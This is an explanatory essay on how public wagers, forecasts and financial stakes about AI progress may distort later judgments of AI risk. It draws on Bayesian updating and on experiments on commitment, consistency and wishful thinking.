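# How public bets on AI progress affect later judgment about AI risk

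## What counts as a public bet on AI progress, and what counts as distortion

A public bet on AI progress is any public act that ties a person's reputation, money or career to a claim about how fast AI will advance. In March 2025, for example, the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu bet $250 against $750 from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Besiroglu bet that by 2030 an AI system would write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. Litt conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

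Many of the people who make such bets also tell governments, companies and the public how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Someone who has spent years saying that progress will stall may dismiss signs of danger, because taking them seriously would mean admitting the earlier mistake. Someone who forecast rapid progress may see danger in every new product, and someone whose income comes from AI may see none. Bets could also improve judgment, since the prospect of losing money or admitting error in public might make people follow the evidence more closely. Telling these effects apart requires a definition of distortion that does not attribute every wrong belief to a bet.

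### Wagers, published forecasts and financial stakes

A wager has named parties, stated terms and a payment. The odds show only part of what each side believes. Besiroglu stood to lose $250 or win $750, so he would profit on average only if the chance of success was above 250/(250 + 750), or 25%, and Litt only if it was below. The odds do not show how far from 25% either man's estimate was. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) give an implied probability of 16.67% for their own wager of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined the crash by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the outcome depends directly on sales and only indirectly on what AI systems can do.

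Money is often the lesser stake in a public bet. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, bet against Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, each man pledged to donate his sum whoever won. The result decides only who picks the charity, so each man is risking his reputation.

Wagers also need a judge. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, lists the terms of one wager: a paper in number theory, no detailed mathematical guidance, and up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who would have to pay if the terms were met, also decides whether they were met.

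A published forecast stakes the forecaster's reputation on a claim, with no opponent and no payment. One online post gave a chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered a wager against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If seven years pass without this happening, the forecaster can fairly answer that a 30% chance left a 70% chance of that result. Forecasters can also change the number at any time without paying anything, which makes it easy to revise a forecast honestly but also to back away from it quietly.

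A financial stake is a gain or loss of money that depends on how AI develops, whether or not the person has said anything about it. Besiroglu had one besides the wager. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) identifies him as a cofounder of Mechanize, a company that makes the practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. The wager's $250 is small next to a share in a company. Litt's stake is harder to price. He earns his living as a mathematician, and he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI will require a radical rethinking of the profession.

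These forms could affect judgment in different ways. A shareholder who has never voiced an opinion has money to protect but no stated position to defend. A forecaster has stated a position but may have no money on it. Someone who makes a wager has stated a position and usually staked a small sum. One person can do all three, so we cannot tell from a change in that person's views which one caused it.

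### Bayes' rule, and a definition of distortion

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far new evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3: one chance that the claim is true for every three that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) use the example of a medical test. Two per cent of a population has a disease, and the test comes back positive for 96% of the people who have it and 8% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 96/8, or 12. A positive result therefore raises the odds of disease from 2:98 to 24:98, a probability of about 20%, so the patient is still probably healthy even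 though the test is good evidence.

Suppose a person gives a 25% probability to the claim that AI will do some piece of expert work by 2030. An AI system then does something that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Odds of 1 to 3 become 9 to 3, so the person's probability should rise to 75%. If they accept which way the evidence points but give it only the square root of its weight, 3 instead of 9, the odds become 3 to 3 and their probability rises only to 50%. Their probability has doubled, and they may sincerely feel that they have changed their mind a lot, but they have under-reacted by 25 percentage points. Someone who over-reacted by counting the evidence as 27 would end at 90%.

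Distortion is the gap between a person's judgment after new evidence and the judgment they would have reached without the public bet. Bayes' rule gives the judgment they should have reached, so it determines whether the gap is a harm or a benefit. Suppose the right answer is 75% and a person who has made a public bet stops at 50%. If they would have stopped at 50% anyway, the bet had no effect and the shortfall is ordinary human error. If they would have reached 75%, the bet left them 25 points short. If they would have stopped at 40%, the bet brought them ten points closer to the right answer.

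Outside a laboratory, people have to estimate for themselves how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same AI demonstration and reach very different conclusions because one thinks the demonstration is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while the other thinks it is three times as likely. The second person may have misjudged the demonstration, or may know something about it that the first does not.

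### People update badly with no bet to defend

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, ran an online experiment with 279 participants, using imaginary firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation around both. Participants knew this, and knew the proportion of good firms in the pool. They then saw one month's growth for one firm. In one task they estimated the probability that the firm was good, and in the other they revised their forecast of its growth for the next month. The two correct answers are the same number. Someone who is 70% sure that the firm is good should expect growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0, or 70.

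Participants' answers about the cause differed considerably from their forecasts. On the cause, 60.8% of answers under-reacted, and the average answer moved 14.3 points, compared with 23.3 under Bayes' rule. On the forecast, 53.9% of answers over-reacted, and the average move was 32.7 points. Much of the difference comes from shortcuts. In 30% of the answers about the cause, participants stayed at the starting probability. In the forecasts, 20% of answers were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad, as if one month had settled what kind of firm it was, and another 12% repeated the figure the participant had seen.

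The under-reaction looks more robust than the over-reaction. When Fan and colleagues reworded the forecast question to ask for the probability that the firm's revenue would go up, people under-reacted in their forecasts as well (an average move of 13.6 against a correct 23.1). The gap between the two tasks almost vanished, though only 60 people took that version. In the main experiment, the average over-reaction also disappeared once they left out answers that fell outside the 0–100 range or moved in the wrong direction, but the gap between the tasks remained.

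These participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but they had announced nothing publicly. The experiment did not involve AI, but something similar might happen with AI news. A person who reads a new test result and asks how capable the system is faces a question like the one about the firm's quality, while asking what next year's system will score is like asking about next month's growth. The same reader could appear to change their view of current capability too little and their forecast too much without ever having made a bet. Tony Fan makes a related point in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, saying that to understand biased reactions outside the laboratory, one has to find out first how people picture the problem.

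Whether people over-react or under-react to evidence also depends on its strength. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a single card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked them to estimate which deck it came from. Participants over-reacted when the decks were nearly alike, treating the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were, and under-reacted when the decks differed sharply. The same pattern appeared in 500 basketball fans' predictions of game results, in more than five million sports-betting transactions, and in the prices of S&P 500 index options.

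Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), an earlier draft of that work, fitted a curve to the card answers. On that curve, people over-react to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and under-react to stronger evidence, so they treat a true ratio of nine as about five. If the curve holds for someone who starts at 25%, that person would end at roughly 62% after seeing such evidence, even without a bet, whereas Bayes' rule gives 75%. A bettor who stops at 50% is therefore 25 points short of Bayes' rule but only about 12 points short of where an ordinary person would end up. Attributing all 25 points to the bet would roughly double its estimated effect.

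People in the betting and options markets over-reacted to news when resolution was far off, when a day's news carries little information, and under-reacted close to the end. People with a long wager on AI could well do the same, becoming too excited or gloomy over early demonstrations and then changing their estimates too little once decisive results arrive. Someone who watched only the last stretch would probably attribute the under-reaction to pride.

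Kapons and Kelly (2026) found that even stock analysts and professional economic forecasters interpret news in light of what they already believe, which the paper attributes to prior beliefs affecting what comes to mind first. Analysts also have published numbers to defend, so commitment to those numbers could produce the same pattern. But if memory is the cause, an analyst who had kept the same belief private should show the same bias.

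### Capability, timeline, danger and safeguards

A person can be right or wrong about four separate things: what AI systems can do now, when they will reach some further level (a timeline), how likely they are to cause a stated harm by a date (a risk estimate), and what technical, corporate or legal safeguards are worth having. Public argument tends to mix them. For example, the post that Barnett and Besiroglu challenged gave a date and a danger in one sentence, and they objected to both the forecast and the call for leaders to raise the alarm.

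Bayes' rule applies to each claim separately, and the same event can have a likelihood ratio of nine for one claim and one for another. Someone who believes that the danger depends on who controls AI systems, or on whether the systems will pursue aims of their own, may learn a great deal about capability from a mathematical proof but almost nothing about danger. A change in someone's forecast of progress should change their risk estimate only if they think the risk differs between fast and slow progress. A person who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% in both cases should stay at 5% when their belief in fast progress rises from 25% to 75%. A person who puts it at 10% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow must, to be consistent, go from 5.5% to 8.5% after the same change in belief.

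There is a serious argument that evidence of AI capability is also evidence of danger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reaction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. A week before the AI proof, forecasters had still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky reasons that the methods behind the proof should work on anything with a result that one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Anyone who accepts that step has to raise their risk estimate. Someone who thinks progress in AI research is much harder to check than a proof has reason to raise it less, and disagreeing about that premise is not in itself evidence of loyalty to an old bet. Yudkowsky has staked his reputation on AI being dangerous, as Litt staked his on slower progress, so the same suspicion and the same defence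 apply to him.

Views on safeguards are less directly tied to forecasts of AI progress than risk estimates are, because they also depend on what the safeguards cost, whether they would work and who would enforce them. A person may raise their risk estimate and still oppose a law they consider useless. Another may have wanted strict testing at a risk of 5% and see no reason to want anything different at 8.5%. A change in expected timing is harder to set aside, because there is less time to prepare if AI arrives years sooner. Someone who shortens their timeline without moving their preferred date for safeguards should explain why.

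### What a study must contain

One person's record cannot show that a public bet distorted their judgment, because nobody can observe how the same person would have judged without the bet. A study therefore needs a comparison group of similar people who made no public bet, saw the same evidence, and gave their judgments at the same times.

A comparison between people who bet and similar people who didn't has to match them on what they believed at the start. If two people follow Bayes' rule perfectly and see evidence for a claim with a likelihood ratio of nine, the one who starts at 25% ends at 75%, while the one who starts at 5% ends at 32% (odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19). People who bet against a claim are likely to be the ones who find it most improbable, so they will look stubborn beside everyone else even if betting has no effect on anybody.

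Random assignment deals with this problem, since the researcher decides by lot who states a position or has money at stake. When people choose their own bets, the next best method is to match them with non-bettors on expertise and earlier beliefs, and to record those beliefs before the evidence arrives, because people misremember them later. Researchers also have to ask about capability, timeline, danger and safeguards separately, preferably in private, as a bettor may have changed their mind without saying so.

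Litt conceded his bet before any AI paper had appeared in the *Annals*. This looks like good updating, but it can't show whether the bet distorted his judgment, because nobody knows when he would have changed his mind if he had never offered the odds. A stubborn refusal to concede would have been inconclusive for the same reason.

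## Theories of why a public bet would change later judgment

Economists and psychologists have proposed several ways a commitment or financial stake could change a person's later judgment. The theories differ on whether these influences change private beliefs or only public statements, and on whether money improves or worsens judgment.

### Repeating a claim in order to look able

In *Preferences for Consistency*, the economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011) built a model in which people stick to an earlier choice because an audience reads a change of mind as weakness. A person publicly chooses between two options, Red and Blue, one of which is right for them, and later chooses again. In the case of AI, Red could be the claim that progress will stall and Blue the claim that it won't.

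In the model, some people are able and know the right answer from the start. The others at first consider the two answers equally likely, and they get a private clue before each of two choices. The first clue points to the right answer with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, where p₂ is at least p₁. The audience sees only the two choices, not the clues or who is able.

Each person gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the right option and 0 for the wrong one, minus β times the probability the audience assigns to their being less able. So β measures how much a person cares about looking able compared with being right. The share of able people in the population is α, so before seeing someone act, the audience believes they are able with probability α.

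In the first round the audience has no idea which option is right, so neither choice looks better and people follow their information. Suppose a less able person chooses Red and then gets a clue pointing to Blue. Able people know the answer from the start and never switch, so the audience concludes that anyone who switches is less able. The reputational penalty for switching is therefore the full β. If all the less able people repeat their first choice, the audience learns nothing from a repeated choice and still gives a probability of 1 − α to the person being less able. The penalty for repeating is then only β(1 − α), which is αβ less than the penalty for switching.

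Against that, the person is now probably repeating a mistake. Let l be the probability they give to Red after both clues. Repeating Red is right with probability l and switching to Blue with probability 1 − l, so repeating gives up 1 − 2l in expected payoff. The person repeats Red when

αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

Suppose a sceptic's first clue, of strength 0.6, pointed to a stall, and the second, of strength 0.8, points the other way. By Bayes' rule, l is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 27%, which makes the right-hand side about 0.45. If αβ is at least that large, the sceptic announces again that progress will stall, while privately thinking there is a 73% chance that it won't. If the audience believes half of all commentators are able, β has to be about 0.91, so looking weak must matter nearly as much to the sceptic as being wrong. If the audience believes nine in ten are able, β only has to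 be 0.51. People whom the public expects to know the answer are therefore under more pressure to stick to their first prediction.

Whether people repeat their first choice also depends on how strong the new evidence is. If the second clue is only as strong as the first, l is exactly 50%, so repeating is as likely to be right as switching, and the slightest concern for reputation is enough to make people repeat. If the second clue has a strength of 0.95, l falls to 7%, and people repeat only if αβ reaches 0.85. People in this model therefore keep their first choice while the evidence is ambiguous, then switch all at once when it gets strong enough.

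The equilibrium in which everyone repeats their earlier position depends heavily on the assumption that the audience takes any switch as proof of weakness. Because nobody switches in that equilibrium, the audience never finds out whether it is right. Falk and Zimmermann defend the assumption by arguing that able people would lose the most by switching. They also point out that if people care little enough about reputation, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the evidence.

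The assumption that able people know the answer from the start looks shakier for AI than for a task with a known answer. Even Litt, a professional mathematician, conceded his wager about AI mathematics more than three years before its deadline, so few people can plausibly appear to have known all along. An audience that remembers this has less reason to judge someone harshly for revising a forecast. The model also leaves out the moment when the audience learns who was right. A wager has such a moment, and a person who expects it next year has more to lose by repeating a claim they privately give a 27% chance. A forecast about 2040 delays that embarrassment, perhaps until after the forecaster's career has ended.

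### What people say and what they believe

In this example, the sceptic's private belief of 27% is what Bayes' rule requires, and only the announcement is wrong. Anyone who relies on the announcement gets bad advice, but hiding a good judgment calls for a different remedy than having a bad one.

*Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a forecaster, Bob, who gave a 75% chance of a recession in January and by February thinks 50% is right. If Bob says 50%, he gives up the credit he would get if the recession came. If he stays at 75%, he looks bad now. So he says 70%, and anyone who knows the habit can guess that he will drop further next month. Christiano suspected that this was mostly unconscious bias in reasonable people. One critic replied online that Bob was reporting his updates dishonestly, and that an employer who cared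 about accuracy would get rid of him.

Another participant noticed that they were discussing two different Bobs. In both cases the evidence supports 50% and the incentives favor 70%. Both Bobs publish a forecast of 70%, but the first believes 50% and the second believes 70%. The first would answer 50% in an anonymous survey and privately bet his own money on it, while the second would answer 70% everywhere and lose money betting on it.

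Slow revision can also be honest. Christiano's example was an event that, if it is coming, has a 1% chance each day of giving a visible sign. Each day without a sign is slight evidence against the event, so its odds halve about every 70 days. A forecaster who starts at 75% should be at 60% after ten quiet weeks and at 43% after twenty. An observer might well conclude that the forecaster was backing down in stages to save face. Many AI timelines work like this, because a year without a breakthrough is weak evidence against one.

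Economists who study professional forecasters have the same difficulty, since surveys collect what forecasters report, which may differ from what they believe. Valchev (2021) presented evidence that forecasters report strategically, and argued that this accounts for what look like mistakes in their beliefs. If that is right, some of the published evidence of forecaster bias reflects incentives, and those forecasters may have held more accurate beliefs than they reported.

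Falk and Zimmermann's model can also cover a person with no audience. People forget the clues they once had but remember what they did, so they may judge their own strength by their past actions, as a stranger would. Someone who has called AI overhyped for ten years then has a reason to keep saying so, even in a diary. In the model, forgetting affects only what people think of their own strength. But a person who remembers their verdict and has forgotten the evidence against it has little reason left to doubt it, so on this reading their private belief is likely to follow their statement.

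Cognitive dissonance is an older theory that deals directly with belief. It holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with their actions, and that they relieve it by changing their beliefs. The discomfort should be worse when they acted freely, because they cannot blame anyone else. In the classic test, people write an essay against their own opinion. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) describes the prediction that those who felt free to refuse will shift further towards the essay's position than those who did not.

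A replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories found no significant difference between people who chose to write against their own opinion and people who were told to, although cognitive dissonance theory predicts that freedom of choice matters. People who wrote against their own opinion did shift compared with people who wrote on a neutral topic. This suggests that a company spokesperson who has to explain every week why the product is safe may come to believe it, whether or not they chose the message.

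In one of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, people gave more consistent answers when someone else was going to use those answers to choose among them. Dissonance cannot explain this difference, because discomfort about one's own inconsistency should be the same whether or not anyone is judging. The same person may well feel both this discomfort and a wish to look consistent to others.

### Money that rewards accuracy and money that rewards an outcome

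The usual argument for putting money on beliefs comes from standard economics, in which a false belief brings no benefit and leads to bad decisions. A person with money at risk therefore has every reason to get the probabilities right. Suppose a researcher pays for accuracy, giving $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who believes 75% can expect $81.25 for saying 75%, and only $75 for saying 50%. Honesty earns the most on average, and working harder to find the right number raises the expected payment. But saying 50% to save face costs this person only $6.25 on average, and plenty of people would pay more than that to avoid looking foolish.

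A bet gives both sides a financial reason to think carefully while they negotiate the odds. Once Besiroglu and Litt had agreed, Besiroglu stood to win $750 or lose $250 whatever he came to believe. A more accurate belief could help him with later decisions but not with this bet, and he now had a reason to hope for one outcome.

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, modelled what hope does. In their theory, part of a person's happiness today comes from looking forward to good outcomes, so a rosy belief is pleasant in itself. It also has a cost, which grows as the belief moves away from what an objective observer would think. A person who strikes the best balance between the two ends up with

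odds held = objective odds × e^(θ × difference in payoff)

where the difference in payoff is how much better off the person is if the claim is true, and θ is large when beliefs are easy to bend. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the stake sitting where the likelihood ratio should be. The person treats their own interest as if it were evidence.

If having a stake triples the odds an investor assigns to success, one whose information supports a 25% chance believes the chance is 50%, and one whose information supports 50% believes it is 75%. A 1% chance becomes about 3%, and a 99% chance hardly changes. Caplin and Leahy therefore expect wishful thinking to be strongest when the outcome is uncertain and a lot depends on it. They sketch an asset bubble that begins with a new and uncertain technology, as wishful thinkers bid its price above what objective buyers would pay.

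Several economists reach a similar result from different starting points. *Priors and Desires* treats what a person stands to gain or lose as a second systematic influence on belief, alongside information. In Kovach's model (*Twisting the truth*, 2020), simply owning something makes its owner think that the situations in which it pays off are more likely. In one of his examples, a person who would have bought an electric car inherits shares in an oil company, starts to think environmental regulation unlikely, and buys a petrol car, even though the electric car would have been the better hedge. Someone who inherits shares in an AI company should likewise come to expect fast progress, light regulation and no disaster, and so take less interest in safeguards, even if they have never said anything in public.

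Wishful thinking depends on everything a person stands to gain or lose, and the bet may be the smallest part. A mathematician who bets $250 that AI will soon write first-rate papers would win $750 if it did, but might also lose their profession. Wishful thinking would then lead the mathematician to doubt the claim they bet on.

Which of the two effects of money is stronger seems to depend on whether effort can settle the question. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the images were ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this bias only when concentrating harder made the image clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns were tied to monetary gains, which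 suggests that fear distorts judgment more than the hope of gain does. If the same holds for AI, paying people for accuracy might help on questions they can research, such as how well a system does on a published test. It would do less for a question like the chance of catastrophe in the 2030s, which is frightening and hard to research.

### Analysts who trust their own information too much

Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, apply the idea to stock analysts. In their model, analysts like to believe that their information is good and that their forecast will therefore be accurate. This belief is pleasant regardless of which outcome would pay. Analysts also want to stay close to other analysts' forecasts. How far they can indulge the pleasant belief depends on how much they lose by being wrong.

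When being wrong has serious consequences for the analysts, they judge the quality of their information roughly correctly, but their wish to stay near the crowd makes them revise too little. When the consequences are minor, they overrate their information and revise too much. The same person can therefore under-react on one question and over-react on another.

Banerjee and colleagues checked this on 16,687 cases from 2007 to 2025 in which an analyst forecast both a company's earnings and its capital spending on the same date. Investors watch earnings closely and judge analysts by their earnings forecasts, while few people check forecasts of capital spending. When analysts raised an earnings forecast by a dollar, earnings tended to come in about six cents above the new forecast, so the revision had been too small. When they raised a capital spending forecast by a dollar, spending tended to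 fall about seven cents short of the new forecast, so the revision had been too large. Analysts over-reacted more at longer horizons, and at three years or more they over-reacted even in their earnings forecasts. For capital spending, more experienced analysts also over-reacted more.

These biases are small, and nobody measured how much being wrong would hurt an analyst. Banerjee and colleagues inferred it from the type of forecast, its horizon and the analyst's seniority, all of which could affect the biases for other reasons. For example, Augenblick and colleagues had already found over-reaction in betting markets when the outcome was far off, though no professional reputation was involved. Still, forecasts about AI vary in the same way. A forecaster who predicts AI's test scores for next quarter will soon be publicly proved right or wrong, while one who predicts what AI will do in 2040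 will not. On this theory, the first should revise too little after news and the second too much.

AI commentators may also not want to stay near the crowd, since some of them built an audience by disagreeing with it. In the same model, an analyst who gains by standing out overreacts to private information, even when they judge its quality correctly.

### Why an ordinary wager cannot price a catastrophe

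All of this assumes that the winner can use the winnings, which isn't true of a bet on whether AI will kill everyone. A ticket that pays $100 if humans go extinct is worthless to its owner, who would be dead. People certain of extinction and people certain of survival would both pay nothing for it, so its price doesn't indicate what they believe.

A bet on catastrophe can pay the worried person first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date. They take $100 now and repay an agreed sum only if the world survives. They think there is a 90% chance they will have to repay, so the fair repayment, ignoring interest, is 100/0.9, or about $111. If the agreed sum is between $100 and $111, both the worried person and a counterparty who sees no danger expect to gain. For a probability p of catastrophe, the fair repayment is 100/(1 − p), which is about $101 at 1%,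 $200 at 50% and $1,000 at 90%. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this form for their bet on the end of the world.

A bet that gives the worried person money now, to be repaid with interest if no catastrophe happens, is a loan. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $163 over ten years. A 10% chance of catastrophe raises the fair repayment to $181, which is equivalent to 6.1% interest a year. Someone who can borrow from a bank at 5% has no reason to accept those terms, since they wouldn't have to repay the bank after a catastrophe either. The lender also has to consider that the borrower might go bankrupt, die or act in bad faith. A 10% chance of not being repaid for these reasons raises the lender's break-even repayment by the same amount as a 10% chance of extinction. The worried person also gains only if they spend the money before the bet comes due. So someone who turns down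 such a bet may still be sincere about the danger.

Reputation is lopsided as well, because if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to see that the worried side was right. If the world survives, someone who put the risk at 10% looks foolish, even though they thought survival was the most likely outcome. Survival is also weak evidence against their estimate. Suppose an observer thinks the risk was equally likely to be 10% or zero. Survival is 0.9 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so the observer's belief that the risk was 10% should fall only from 50% to 47%. A person who barely changes their view after a quiet decade may look as if they are protecting an old prediction when they are following Bayes' rule.

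### What each theory predicts about later evidence

In the earlier example, someone publicly gives a claim about AI progress a 25% chance, then sees evidence that should raise their estimate to 75%.

| Theory | Public answer | Anonymous answer | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling to an audience | Stays near 25% | 75% | An audience that does not punish revision |
| Self-image or dissonance | Below 75% | Below 75% | Never having taken the position |
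| Payment for accuracy | Closer to 75% than without payment | Closer to 75% than without payment | Ending the payment |
| Wishful thinking, with a stake in slow progress | Below 75% | Below 75% | Selling the stake |
| Wishful thinking, with a stake in fast progress | Above 75% | Above 75% | Selling the stake |

Three of these theories predict that the public answer will be too low, so that answer alone does very little to show which theory is right. An anonymous survey would separate the effect of an audience from the rest. To separate commitment from money, a researcher needs people whose statements conflict with their holdings, such as a commentator who predicted that AI progress would stall and later inherited shares in a chipmaker. That person should go on expecting a stall if commitment dominates, but should become more optimistic about AI soon after inheriting the shares, before any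 new evidence appears, if wishful thinking does.

Someone who has publicly called AI safe has two motives to favour a low risk estimate, protecting their reputation and wanting to believe that AI won't kill them. For someone who has publicly called AI dangerous, the two motives partly cancel, because reputation favours a high estimate and fear favours a low one. People who have vouched for AI's safety would therefore be slower to react to bad news than those who have warned of its danger. This prediction is weaker for people whose salaries depend on public concern about AI, because they do best if the public stays worried and no catastrophe happens.

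## Experiments on stating an opinion before the evidence arrives

A researcher can test whether stating an opinion changes later judgment by having one group state theirs, keeping a second group silent, and then giving both groups the same evidence. Falk and Zimmermann ran an experiment of this kind at the University of Bonn, using a bowl of peas.

### The bowl of peas

Fifty-four people, mostly undergraduates, sat around a table with a bowl of peas in the middle and estimated how many it held. The bowl held 3,000. An estimate within 5% earned €10, and each further five percentage points of error cost 50 cents, so someone who was 17% off earned €8.50.

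Twenty-eight participants wrote down a first estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then read on an information sheet that a group's average guess is often close to the truth and that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average for the same bowl. They could revise their estimate, and only the final one counted for pay. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long and got the same sheet before writing anything down. Nobody knew in advance that a hint was coming.

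Only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the true count of 3,000 than the hint of 2,615, and anyone who copied the hint would have earned €9. Yet the people who had recorded an estimate finished, on average, 464 peas further from the hint than the silent group and 512 peas further from the truth. In the silent group, 54% of final answers were within 300 of the hint, compared with 28% among those who had recorded an estimate. Many of them had kept their first number or barely moved from it. The extra error of 512 peas is 17% of 3,000, so under the pay rule the early estimate cost them about €1.70 on average out of a possible €10.

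The silent group's answers show roughly what the others would have concluded if they had not committed themselves, so the 512 peas are an estimate of distortion in the sense used here. The estimate is loose because the groups were small and final answers ranged from 500 to 5,800. The difference in distance from the hint is statistically significant on one test (p < 0.02) but falls just short of the usual threshold on another (p < 0.07). The difference in accuracy is significant on both.

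Falk and Zimmermann argue against the explanation that people who wrote a number first had thought harder about it and so had better reason to trust it, because harder thinking should have made their answers more accurate, and their answers were less accurate. It is harder to rule out that writing down a number turns a vague impression ("a few thousand") into a definite belief ("3,400"), which then competes with the hint. People who wrote nothing may never have formed such a belief. If so, pride has little to do with the result, and a more forgiving audience wouldn't change it.

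In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) again found that writing down an initial estimate made final beliefs substantially less accurate. They concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explains the effect well. In the 2011 experiment, the experimenter had walked over to each person and seen their estimate, so a wish to impress the experimenter could have explained the result. An internal desire would affect people even with no observer in the room.

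Falk and Zimmermann think it matters that the number of peas in a bowl doesn't change. Sticking to an earlier answer stops looking like strength once everybody knows that circumstances have changed, which is why politicians who change position are careful to explain what changed. Some claims about AI concern things that change. "Today's systems can't write a publishable proof" could be true in 2023 and false in 2026, and the person who said it can admit this without embarrassment. But "No system will write one before 2030" has a fixed answer, so anyone who abandons it admits a misjudgment. If Falk and Zimmermann are right, commitment should interfere more with revising timelines than with revising views of what AI can do now.

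### Offhand answers

A statement can affect a later decision even if it was made privately and without much thought. In another of the 2011 experiments, 64 people filled in a questionnaire, which for half of them included a question about how much they would give to charity if they had €15. The average answer was €4.27. Soon afterwards, everyone received a real €15 and could donate any part of it. People who had answered the question gave €5.38 on average, about 30% less than the €7.63 given by those who had not seen it. Almost two thirds of those who had answered gave exactly the amount they had named.

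Falk and Zimmermann also asked students whether the murderer in a short text should stay in prison for life. Of the 48 who got only this question, 92% said yes. Of the 47 who were first asked whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance, 68% supported life in prison. The first question may have reminded students of an argument for mercy, so this result is weaker evidence that people want to be consistent than the donation result, where the earlier question contained no argument. Either way, the situation resembles AI policy, where people often endorse a broad principle, such as not holding back innovation, well before they see the text of a particular safeguard.

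### When others choose whom to trust

The peas experiment had almost no audience, but Falk and Zimmermann included one in their letter-counting experiment. Sixty-four people looked at a text of 1,966 letters for 60 seconds and estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in it, then did the same with a second text. Both texts contained 233 e's. The estimators knew the two counts were equal but got no feedback between estimates. Another 32 people, the choosers, each picked one of two estimators for a third, similar task, and earned more if that estimator did well. Choosers saw only the gap between each candidate's first and second estimates. Estimators earned €10 if they were picked. A control group of 72 people made the same two estimates with no chooser.

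Three quarters of the choosers picked the candidate whose two answers were closer together. A candidate whose answers were within five of each other had about a 70% chance of getting the job, and one whose answers differed by more than 31 had about a 22% chance. The estimators evidently expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in the control group, and the correlation between first and second answers was 0.94, compared with 0.37.

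Some of that steadiness was probably reasonable, since both texts had the same answer and a careful person would use both readings. If the control group's 0.37 is the correlation between two fresh readings by one person, averaging the two for the second answer would give a correlation of about 0.83. By that standard, the control group seems to have relied on its first reading too little and the people with an audience too much.

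The link between gap and accuracy gives stronger evidence that people were copying their first number. In the control group, people with smaller gaps were more accurate (the correlation between gap and total error was 0.43), so the choosers' rule was reasonable. If everyone had averaged their readings, the gaps would have halved but the same people would still have had the smallest ones, so the link would have remained. With choosers present, it almost disappeared, because anyone could get a small gap by repeating their first number.

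*Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) emphasizes that people value consistency because it does go with skill. For AI, the more worrying point is that rewarding consistency makes it a worse sign of skill. If a newspaper editor or a minister picks advisers for having held the same view for ten years, every would-be adviser has a reason to stick to one view, and the editor or minister soon can't tell the knowledgeable ones from the rest.

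### Erased, unsigned and signed

Long before these experiments, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), had varied how public the first opinion was. They used a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A person picks which of three lines is as long as a given line, an easy choice, after learning that several other people have all picked the same wrong line. In the version most relevant here, students sat behind partitions and saw lights on a panel that supposedly showed the others' answers. An accomplice of the experimenters controlled the lights, which were unanimously and plainly wrong on 24 of 36 trials. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often students made the same mistake.

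| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Errors in the group's direction (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote their answer on an erasable pad, and wiped it after each trial | 3.90 |
| Wrote their answers on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away | 1.37 |
| Wrote their answers on a signed sheet, which they handed in | 1.38 |

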